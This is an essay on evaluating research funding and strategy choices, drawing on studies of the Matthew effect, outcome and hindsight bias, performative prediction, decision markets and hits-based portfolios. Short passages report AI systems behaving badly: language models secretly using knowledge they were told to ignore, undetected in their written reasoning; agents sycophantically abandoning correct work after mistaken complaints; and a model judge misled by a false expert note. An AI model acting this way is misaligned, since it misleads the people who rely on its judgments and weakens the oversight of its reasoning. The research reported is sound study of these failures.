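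The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected the same thing to happen to his student S. K. Roy, who had run important experiments on rice but had no doctorate. Haldane thought people would conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it."

Merton also described a broader process, cumulative advantage, in which scientists who start with better training, positions or resources keep gaining more of them. He thought other processes would eventually limit how far the gaps widen. The two effects can combine when someone famous supports a research direction, since their support may attract citations to the existing work and also bring in the people and money to produce more.

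### Near-winners and near-losers

Famous scientists may also be better scientists, so Merton's examples can't establish how much of their success comes from recognition. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) addressed this by comparing young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won a €250,000 early-career grant with those who had narrowly missed it. The two groups' applications had received nearly identical scores.

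Over the next eight years, the near-winners collected about €180,000 more in grants than the near-losers, not counting the first one. Some 26% won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the near-losers, and 28% became full professors, compared with 19%. But publications and citations did not jump at the funding line, so the first grant doesn't seem to have produced noticeably better work.

Part of the gap arose because fewer near-losers applied for the mid-career grant, 40% compared with 59% of near-winners. Among those who applied, 25% of near-losers and 44% of near-winners succeeded. If near-losers had applied as often as near-winners, with the same 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. Discouragement seems to explain roughly a third of the gap. Bol and colleagues think the earlier award may have impressed reviewers, though the winners may also have had more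 time to write a good proposal.

American data also suggest that funding does little to improve the quality of research, at least as measured by citations. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* found that laboratories with more funding published more papers, but the average paper's citation score barely changed. Better-funded laboratories did have higher-scoring top papers, but this was true of funding that arrived after the paper as well as before it, which suggests that the link exists mainly because good papers attract funding.

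An early failure may even precede stronger work. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied for NIH grants averaging $1.3 million over five years. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by applicants who narrowly missed funding were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 13.3% for applicants who narrowly won it. The two groups published about as many papers per person.

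These figures cover only scientists who stayed in the NIH system, and a near miss raised the chance of leaving permanently by 12.6%. If weaker scientists were more likely to leave, the remaining near-losers would look better even if they had learned nothing from failing. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing near-winners with the fewest hits until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-losers still performed better.

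This is a good test, but it may not be enough. Suppose there are 100 near-winners and 100 near-losers, and half of each group goes on to do strong work and half weak work. Ninety near-winners stay regardless of how their work goes, so 45 of them are strong. All 50 strong near-losers stay, but only 28 weak ones do. Removing 12 weak near-winners leaves 78 people in each group, and 58% of the near-winners are strong, compared with 64% of the near-losers. The gap remains even though failure improved nobody's work. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they included everyone who was still publishing. That makes selective dropout a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since people whose work goes badly may also stop publishing.

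Applying the earlier formula to these studies shows how much depends on the result that people choose to check. Imagine a committee that tosses a coin between two equally good applicants, then looks at cases where only one of them succeeded:

| Result used as the check | Chosen | Not chosen | How often the coin toss looks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary direction succeeds | 30% | 5% | 89% |
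| Dutch researcher wins a later grant | 26% | 10% | 76% |
| Dutch researcher becomes a full professor | 28% | 19% | 62% |
| NIH applicant's paper is a hit | 13.3% | 16.1% | 44% |

Across the three real results, the coin toss looks best when judged by another committee's approval, and slightly worse than chance when judged by citations to the later work. A funder should therefore be wary of using its winners' later grants and jobs as evidence that it chose well.

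These studies probably understate the effect for whole research directions. A scientist who loses a grant can apply elsewhere, and in the second five years the NIH near-losers received about as much NIH funding as the near-winners. But if a direction loses its team, there may be nobody left to apply for funding to continue it.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can rerun the history of a scientific field, but sociologists have done something similar with music. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

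When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs became less popular. It also became harder to predict which songs would be the most popular, because different songs took the lead in different worlds. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality still mattered. The songs people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the songs they liked least rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere.

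An observer who saw only one world would have seen participants largely agree about the best songs and might have concluded that the winning songs were obviously better. Scientists are in the same position with their own field, because they can see only one history of it.

The effect could be stronger in research than with songs, because researchers who join a direction may well make it more productive, whereas downloading a song doesn't improve it. Or it could be weaker, because an experiment can fail however popular the idea behind it is. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover from an early deficit. Many people follow the crowd, but a substantial number choose the better option on its merits, their choices encourage others, and eventually it takes the lead. This requires people to recognise the better option while it is still unpopular.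 Listeners can judge a song in three minutes, but a research direction may need years of work before anyone can see its merits.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea succeeds because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is neural networks. Most of the algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at training networks. Training mainly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and these processors handled instructions one after another and kept waiting for data from memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, could do many simple multiplications at once, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores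 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered too. LISP and Prolog, the standard AI languages until the mid-1990s, were well suited to the explicit rules of symbolic AI but made neural networks much harder to build.

This early success was mostly luck, since the people who built chips for games weren't endorsing neural networks. Success became self-fulfilling later. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies design chips for ideas that have already succeeded. Those ideas then run faster and attract more researchers, while others fall behind. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a design meant to fix some weaknesses in image recognition. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard neural networks.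 *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the design behind most language models. Chips specialised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion.

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks ran slowly on GPUs, which is evidence that they were at a disadvantage, but not that they would have succeeded without it. A laboratory with two years to work has a good reason to prefer an idea that its machines can run. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the result 20 years later that the rejected idea was worse.

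### A judge that is accurate and still wrong

Even if training a judge on more results made its forecasts accurate, that wouldn't guarantee good choices when the forecasts affect the results. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

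Write L(m, w) for the average error of model m in the world that results when people act on model w. A model s is performatively stable if no other model would be more accurate in the world that s creates:

L(s, s) ≤ L(m, s) for every model m

Retraining a stable model on new data leaves it unchanged. A model o is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model operates in its own world:

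L(o, o) ≤ L(m, m) for every model m

Suppose that with funding, direction A succeeds 30% of the time and direction B 50%. Without funding, each succeeds 5% of the time. A judge forecasts each direction's chance of success, and the funder backs the one with the higher forecast. The judge's error is the squared difference between forecast and result (1 for success, 0 for failure), summed over both directions.

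| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Funder backs | Actual success rates | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | A | A 30%, B 5% | 0.26 |
| 5% | 50% | B | A 5%, B 50% | 0.30 |

Both judges are stable, and their forecasts match the success rates exactly. But the first judge chooses the worse direction every time. Retraining it won't help, because all its data come from a world where nobody funds B.

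The first judge has the lower error, because a 30% chance is easier to predict than a 50% one. Rewarding judges for accuracy would therefore favour the one that makes the worse choice. Perdomo and colleagues show the same incentive with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the effect is moderate, the stable forecast might be 75% heads, and the coin then comes up heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then comes up heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

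Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, retraining converges to a stable model whose error is close to the lowest possible. One condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the world. A funder who always backs the higher forecast violates this condition, because a tiny change in the forecasts can move the whole budget from A to B. The proof also concerns only prediction error, which in this example is lower for the wrong choice.

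Publishing a forecast can also make it false, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. If a judge announces that a direction is promising because few people work on it, enough researchers may move into it to make the claim untrue.

### Why honest forecasts need some random choices

The judge could instead forecast what each direction would achieve if the funder backed it. This is the right question, but the funder can check the forecast only for the direction it chooses. If the judge wrongly gives B a 10% chance of success with funding, the funder backs A and nobody discovers the error.

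The same gap gives forecasters a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies markets in which experts earn money by improving the forecast for each available option, and a manager picks the option with the best forecast. Suppose the manager must choose between two software developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing because nobody can check the forecast for A. The expert does better by also pushing B's forecast below 70%. The manager then hires A, and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast.

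Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honesty the uniquely best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts forecast. For example, the manager could pick the favourite 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time, and pay experts their usual score for the chosen option divided by the probability of choosing it. When the less likely option is chosen, its score is multiplied by 20, but this happens only one time in 20, so on average experts gain nothing by influencing the choice.

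The random choices would also show the funder how B performs with funding. The average loss need not be large. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, as in the laboratory example, choosing B 5% of the time loses 0.2 per decision. But it would be hard to tell ten people to spend two years on the direction that everyone expects to be worse. Making the random choice rarer doesn't really solve this, because the payments grow as the probability shrinks. At one chance in 1,000, the manager has to multiply the score by 1,000, and the possible loss has no upper limit as the probability approaches zero.

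The requirement can be avoided in special cases. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that the decision need not be random if experts report at the same time without seeing each other's forecasts, because under certain conditions none can be sure which option will win. Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder also consider asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every option. This can work if the expert's payment is aligned with the decision maker's interests, but the decision maker then learns less about the rejected options.

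Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that experts care about the choice only because of how it affects their scores. This is often false in research, where the people who know most about direction A may hope to work on it. For them, a small payment for an accurate forecast could easily matter less than getting A funded.

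## Does a good result show that the decision was good?

Results can depend on a funder's judgment, and knowing a result can change how people judge the decision behind it. Suppose the laboratory chose direction A, which had a one-in-five chance of success but was the better choice on average. Two years later, A has produced nothing. A reviewer might decide that A's chances had obviously been closer to one in 20. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was after learning it. Or the reviewer might accept the one-in-five figure but mark the choice down because A failed, which is outcome bias.

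*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) summarises a 1975 study in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave people short scenarios and asked how probable various endings were. Some participants learned the ending first, then had to estimate what people who didn't know it would answer. They gave that ending a higher probability than the uninformed participants actually did. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the scenario they considered relevant, so a reviewer who knows that A failed may misjudge the original reasons for trying A as well as its odds of success.

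### The same operation, rated twice

Baron and Hershey wanted to measure outcome bias separately, so they told participants the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients, and his physician went ahead with it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they learned nothing new from his death about whether an 8% risk was worth taking.

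Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of comparisons, but many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Four further experiments extended the result to gambles for money and to ratings of the decision maker's competence. People also rated a gambler's thinking as better when the option the gambler had turned down went badly. So if a rival laboratory tries B and fails, the choice of A will probably look wiser.

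Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, published their analysis plan and then repeated the bypass case with 692 people. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. Participants rated the decision between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher when the patient survived. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the smaller figure would mean a 71% chance that a random participant who read that the patient survived gave a higher rating than a random participant who read that the patient died. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success, though that estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08).

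*Twin-2K-500* (2025) tested a harder version on more than 2,000 people. The risk of death was 8% for the operation that succeeded and 2% for the one that failed, so the physician whose patient died had made the safer choice. People still gave that physician the lower rating, 0.88 compared with 1.66.

### Coaches, strikers and auditors

Basketball coaches also seem to judge decisions by their results, even though they have more at stake than people rating imaginary physicians. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price studied how coaches change their strategy after a game. Teams that lose by one point are about as good as teams that win by one, with nearly identical records over the five games before and after. But coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to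 *The Blame Game*, Price's account of the study in Behavioral Scientist.

They also responded to luck. A coach has almost no influence over how accurately opponents shoot free throws, yet when opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters. The effect is small, but it should be zero. BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again* reports that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season. Lefgren and colleagues had earlier found the same habit in American football, where coaches revised the offence even when it wasn't to blame for the loss.

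Some coaches may know that a close loss means little but change the line-up anyway to satisfy an owner who cares only about wins. The owner then has the bias, but the decision still depends on luck. *Replication* (2023) found the pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League as well, though it has weakened over time in some cases.

*Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) found something similar in football. It examined more than 13,000 shots that hit the post or crossbar, of which 2,387 went in. Each goal was matched with misses from within 45 centimetres of the same spot, and there was no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. Journalists nevertheless gave the scorers much higher ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match (*Skill vs luck*, The Conversation). The higher ratings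 may be reasonable if a match rating covers what a player contributed, luck included. The extra playing time is harder to defend, because coaches had no reason to expect the lucky scorers to play any better in the next match.

Auditors, who check companies' accounts, face this problem in court. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues note in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* that litigants tend to blame auditors for failing to foresee a client's later financial trouble. The opposite mistake is also possible. An auditor may have good reason to investigate a suspicious account, spend a week on it and find nothing wrong. A manager who judges by results would see a wasted week and might discourage the next investigation. A research manager could discourage exploratory pilots in the same way.

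It is less clear how much legal training reduces hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes a summary of earlier research, in which students and potential jurors were clearly more likely to find negligence when they knew harm had followed. The evidence on professional judges was "sparse and mixed".

### What a single result is worth

Results can still be useful to reviewers, who usually know less than the decision maker did. In the bypass experiment, participants knew everything the physician knew. But the laboratory may have chosen A because of unpublished pilot data, and A's success would be some evidence that the data were good. Baron and Hershey accept this use of results, especially when decision makers have a reason to mislead the reviewer about what they knew.

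Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. Suppose half of all research-direction decisions are sound, and that sound ones succeed 20% of the time and poor ones 10%. A reviewer who knows nothing else about a decision should then conclude

P(sound | success) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 67%

P(sound | failure) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 47%

A success is fairly good evidence that the decision was good, but 85% of these decisions fail, and a failure lowers the estimated chance of a good decision by only three points. The reviewer should expect most decisions to fail whether they were good or bad, as should a funder whose portfolio relies on a few large successes.

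Results matter less when the reviewer already has good evidence about the decision:

| Probability that the decision was sound, before the result | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 47% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |

We can use the same arithmetic to check whether a reviewer has overreacted to a failure. Suppose a reviewer thinks a decision is 50% likely to be sound, then lowers that to 20% after the project fails. That is correct only if sound decisions fail at most a quarter as often as poor ones. Even if every poor decision failed, sound ones would have to succeed at least 75% of the time. Few people would claim that success rate for ambitious research, so the reviewer is probably treating bad luck as bad judgment.

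The 20% and 10% are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures for research directions. If sound decisions succeeded 90% of the time and poor ones 10%, a single failure would lower the estimated chance that a decision was sound from 50% to 10%, and judging by results would be reasonable. With success rates of 20% and 10%, a reviewer would need results from many decisions to learn much about the person making them.

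Researchers have disagreed about whether judging by results is a bias. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research that found people judging by results but didn't establish that they were wrong to. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism relied on "a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent". Affirming the consequent here means arguing that because sound decisions succeed and this decision succeeded, it must have been sound. Success doesn't prove that, but if sound decisions succeed more often than unsound ones, it is a good reason to raise the probability that the decision was sound, for example from 50% to 67%. Economists apply a similar standard to pay. Under Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, a result should be rewarded only to the extent that it is evidence of performance. Gauriot and Page found that football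 coaches violate this principle.

A result can also help with the next decision even when it is not a fair way to judge the last one. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. Each draw is informative if nobody knows how many of the cards are red, but people learn nothing from a run of black cards if they know that the deck is ordinary and that each card goes back before the next draw. Research is usually more like the unknown deck. When A fails, the laboratory should probably lower its estimate for similar directions, even if choosing A was right given what it knew.

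### Language models that know the ending

In AI debate the judge is often a language model, and a known outcome can affect these models' judgments too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found that hindsight bias was common, though all 20 models are now old.

Newer models do better on simple cases. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible sequels. A model estimated how likely a sequel was. In a separate session, it was told that the sequel had happened and asked to reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash were also told to set the outcome aside, their estimates fell slightly instead of rising, perhaps because they overcorrected,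 though Jhang doesn't identify a cause. Dropping that instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 percentage points and those of one Gemini setting by 0.9.

These effects are small, but the task was easy in one respect, because the outcome was a sentence in the prompt and it was obvious what the model had to disregard. A judge reviewing a famous research decision would have learned the outcome in training, from many different texts.

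That kind of knowledge is much harder to set aside. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some resolved before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. They told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. If this had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the performance gap, so the models were still benefiting from answers they were supposed to ignore.

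Li and colleagues have good evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the worse results on later questions. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last quarter of 2024 and GPT-5.1's did not. On questions from that quarter, DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

Models trained specifically to reason had a larger gap than the others, even though their explanations almost never mentioned anything after the cutoff, so checking the written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. If so, the research decisions that people most want to learn from, such as whether to keep funding neural networks in 1970,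 may be the worst ones for a language model to grade.

Another evaluator's verdict can mislead a model judge much as an outcome does. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges checked the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. The judge that had also seen a false note from an "expert" pre-screening still failed the work. A prize or a large grant could similarly influence a judge's view of a research direction.

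### Warnings, blind review and written records

The simplest remedy is to tell evaluators to ignore the result. This was enough in Jhang's short situations, but it removed only about half of the result's influence in the forecasting study, and telling a model to ignore information can backfire in other settings. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two older models to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with a blind answer, which the model gave when the description left out race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance from the blind answer was 3.85 on a log-odds scale. Telling the model to ignore race and gender increased it to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. The instructions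 reduced the average favouritism towards some groups but made individual decisions less like the blind ones.

Christian and Mazor had more success when they let the model consult a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the person's race or gender, which people can't do. The model mostly accepted the copy's answer. They didn't test this on outcomes, but it should also work when the outcome is in the case file, because the laboratory could delete the outcome and give the file to a new copy. It won't work when the outcome is in the model's training data, because every copy knows it.

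Deleting the stated result from a write-up is not enough to hide it, because hindsight can shape the rest of the text. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared medical cases written up for benchmarks with the structured records available when the patients arrived. Diagnosis was much easier from the write-ups. Some of that difference may come from information that doctors had on arrival but the structured records lack, so the difference is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The write-ups inflated the models' scores more than they changed the models' ranking, so the problem is less worrying if the aim is only to compare systems.

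Choosing which true facts to include can also reveal the outcome. In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), language models ran simulated technology firms through fifty years of history, and a model judge wrote each briefing after seeing how the period had turned out. One briefing for 1990 highlighted a 1989 proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, the physics laboratory where the World Wide Web began. A briefing writer in 1990 would have had little reason to single it out. The scoring rules also rewarded firms for avoiding hindsight, and therefore for committing to very little about the future.

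Separating the evaluators' jobs is a good safeguard. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which evaluates medical decisions, uses a separate check with access to the later evidence to look for signs that a system used information before it was released. This check does not score the quality of care. Each piece of evidence has a random four-character code, so a system that cites a code before its release has plainly seen something it shouldn't have.

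Blind review discards any legitimate evidence that the result provides about the quality of the decision. The laboratory could recover some of this evidence by having the reviewer grade the decision blind, then revealing the result and asking for a revised grade. A reviewer who lowered the grade from 50% to 20% would have to explain what justified such a large change.

Written records should reduce hindsight bias. If the laboratory writes down its reasons and its one-in-five estimate before starting on A, nobody can later claim that the estimate was one in 20 or that failure was always obvious. But records won't remove outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's participants were told about the 8% risk and still rated the physician lower when the outcome was bad.

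The timing of the record matters a great deal, at least for AI agents. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had agents list their main claims, evidence and confidence before reading a user's complaint. In one code-review test, mistaken complaints led the weakest model to abandon correct work 28% of the time and the strongest 9% without the list, and both rates fell to zero with it. Writing the list after reading the complaint recovered very little of the benefit.

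A complaint differs from a research result, and the agents could often point to a passing test, whereas the laboratory's record would be mostly judgments. People can also deliberately make their estimates vague enough to fit any outcome. A useful record for A would therefore include a probability, the pilot results behind it, the case for B and what the laboratory would accept as evidence that it had been wrong. Reviewers could then check whether the pilot results supported the estimate without knowing whether A succeeded.

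In a live debate about A and B, the result of the choice can't distort the judge's verdict because there is no result yet, though the verdict can still be wrong for many other reasons. Developers would lose this advantage if they trained debaters on historical decisions, because the debaters and the judge would probably all know the results.

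## When was a failed bet still the right choice?

Some research directions are worth choosing even though they will probably fail, because the rare successes are large enough to make up for the failures. A set of projects chosen on this basis is called a hits-based portfolio. Open Philanthropy, a US funder now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the idea in a 2016 essay, *Hits-based Giving*, which said it was open to funding work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the average benefit was high enough. In the essay's example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

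The essay's main evidence is a few famous successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick funded crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. According to a footnote, survivorship bias is possible, but few prominent philanthropists were interested in these issues. That reduces the concern a little, but even a few funders could still have made many failed grants that go unnoticed.

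Economists have better evidence that the returns to research are skewed. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earn between 48% and 93% of all profits, depending on the sample. These figures cover only products that worked and reached the market, so the returns to all research projects must be even more uneven.

Scherer simulated this with a dartboard of 100 cells, each holding a random payoff. The typical cell paid about $1,000, but the best cell on a board averaged $334,532. When each throw cost $6,000, only 22 of the 100 cells were worth hitting. Someone throwing at random would therefore lose money on most throws, yet the most profitable number of throws that Scherer tried was 50, with an average gain of $149,829. (The results were erratic, and 20 throws did nearly as well.)

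### Twenty bets

Suppose a funder can spend 1 on a risky bet, which has a 5% chance of returning 100 and otherwise returns nothing, or on a safe project that always returns 2. The bet returns

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5

on average, so it is better than the safe project by 3. It also fails 95% of the time. If the funder makes 20 independent bets, the chance that they all fail is

0.95²⁰ = 36%

Suppose an adviser, human or AI, earns a point whenever the recommended project returns more than it cost. Recommending the safe project always earns a point, while recommending the bet earns 0.05 points on average. The adviser will learn to always recommend the safe project, which gives up 60% of the available value.

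Knowing what the rejected option would have produced doesn't solve this. Suppose someone ran both projects and gave the adviser a point for picking the one that did better. The safe project would win 95% of the comparisons, because a win by 2 counts as much as a win by 98. A graded score works only if the scale goes high enough. If the safe project scores 2, a hit must score more than 40 for the bet to do better on average. On a scale from 0 to 10, the bet could average at most 0.5.

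The funder should instead add up the returns on the whole portfolio and compare the total with what safe projects would have returned. Twenty bets return 100 on average, and 20 safe projects return 40. But this comparison is reliable only if there are many bets:

| Number of bets | Chance that all fail | Chance of returning more than the same number of safe projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
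| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 88% |

A portfolio's total also can't show which choices were good. If one bet in 20 pays off, the total looks excellent even if several of the others were foolish.

The laboratory in the first row of the table has 20 researcher-years and can make one large bet. If a failure would close the laboratory, the safe project may be the right choice for it. Somebody who funds 100 laboratories would want most of them to take the bet. So an adviser to the laboratory and an adviser to its funder could give opposite recommendations about the same direction and both be right.

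### Paying for several attempts at once

A portfolio can also consist of several attempts at one goal. Nelson (1959) studied this in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written at RAND, a research organisation that was advising the US Air Force. Scherer goes through an example Nelson published two years later, about developing a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of turning out well. If it does, finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months.

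If the Air Force builds n prototypes at the same time and finishes one of the best, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

where 0.6ⁿ is the chance that none of them turns out well.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
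| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Building two prototypes is both cheaper and faster than building one. If delay is also given a cost, building three is best, even though the Air Force will always abandon two of them. A reviewer who graded each prototype separately would give this best plan a failure rate of 67%.

Scherer points out that Nelson overlooked the option of building the prototypes one after another and stopping when one turns out well. With a limit of three prototypes, this lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. It is the better plan if the delay doesn't matter.

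Nelson recommends parallel attempts mainly in the early stages, when nobody knows which approach is best and trying one takes few resources compared with finishing it. By this standard, the laboratory should run short pilots of both A and B, but pursuing both to the end would take a lot of resources.

In 1942 it was reasonable for US officials to support the centrifuge as a way to produce material for the atomic bomb, even though they cancelled the centrifuge plant that November. It was one of five methods they were supporting, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. The apparent ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, and the centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries.

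Even the best plan can fail completely. Scherer considers experiments that cost $1,000 each and have a 1% chance of success, where a success is worth $25,000 a year for about two decades. If all the experiments have to run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, and there is about a one-in-three chance that all 108 fail.

### When the bets fail together

These calculations assume that the bets are independent. Suppose instead that all 20 of the funder's bets depend on one assumption, such as that future AI systems will resemble today's language models. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each bet has a 10% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each bet still has a 5% chance overall and still returns 5 on average, but the chance that all 20 fail rises from 36% to

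0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ = 56%

Making more bets no longer helps much. With 100 of them, the chance that they all fail is still 50%, compared with 0.6% for independent bets. Statisticians can convert correlated bets into an equivalent number of independent ones:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two bets, 1/19 in this example. The 20 bets therefore spread risk only as well as 10 independent ones, and adding more bets could never spread it better than 19 independent ones would.

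Scherer warns that an organisation running several trials may favour the same broad technical approach in all of them. Separate organisations can make the same mistake, since, as *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* notes, many strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge. AI advisers could make this worse. If 100 laboratories ask the same model which direction to pursue, they may all make nearly the same bet.

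Many real portfolios are also small. *Our 'Second Chance' Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants* (Youngs, 2017) describes four grants, totalling $10.8 million, that Open Philanthropy made to scientists who had applied to a government programme for transformative research. Four independent bets with the earlier example's 5% chance of success would all fail 81% of the time, so even a complete failure would be weak evidence about whether the method of choosing them was good.

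### Tolerating early failure

A funder who wants risky research also has to give researchers a reason to attempt it. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a worker who has two periods and can either use a conventional method or try a new one. Suppose the conventional method works half the time. The new method either works 80% of the time or never works, and both are equally likely, so a first attempt has a 40% chance of success. A worker who tries it continues after a success and goes back to the conventional method after a failure. The expected number of successes is then

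Conventional method = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

New method first = 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02

Trying the new method is the better choice, even though the first attempt fails 60% of the time. But if the employer fires anyone who fails in the first period, the expected number of successes falls to 0.75 for the conventional method and 0.72 for the new one. A worker who wants as many successes as possible will then choose the conventional method.

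Manso shows that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, then rewards later success. Under this contract, a worker who succeeds and then fails earns less than one who fails twice, because the sequence of results is evidence of which method the worker chose. In Manso's example, a worker who uses the safe method has a 25% chance of succeeding and then failing, compared with 8% for one who tries the new method. The chance of failing twice is slightly higher with the new method, at 30% compared with 25%.

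*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory with a simulated lemonade stand. Participants ran the stand for 20 periods and began with a letter from the previous manager, who had done fairly well in the business district. They could adjust that manager's recipe or look for a better location. The best location was near the school, but it needed a very different recipe.

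| How participants were paid | Share who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from the last ten periods | 80% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last ten periods, but the game ended early if initial profits were low | 45% |

Adding a payment for people whose game ended early raised the last figure to 65%. The differences are large, but participants could try a new location in a few minutes and see the profit immediately. A scientist may wait years to learn whether a new direction was better.

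### Two ways to fund biologists

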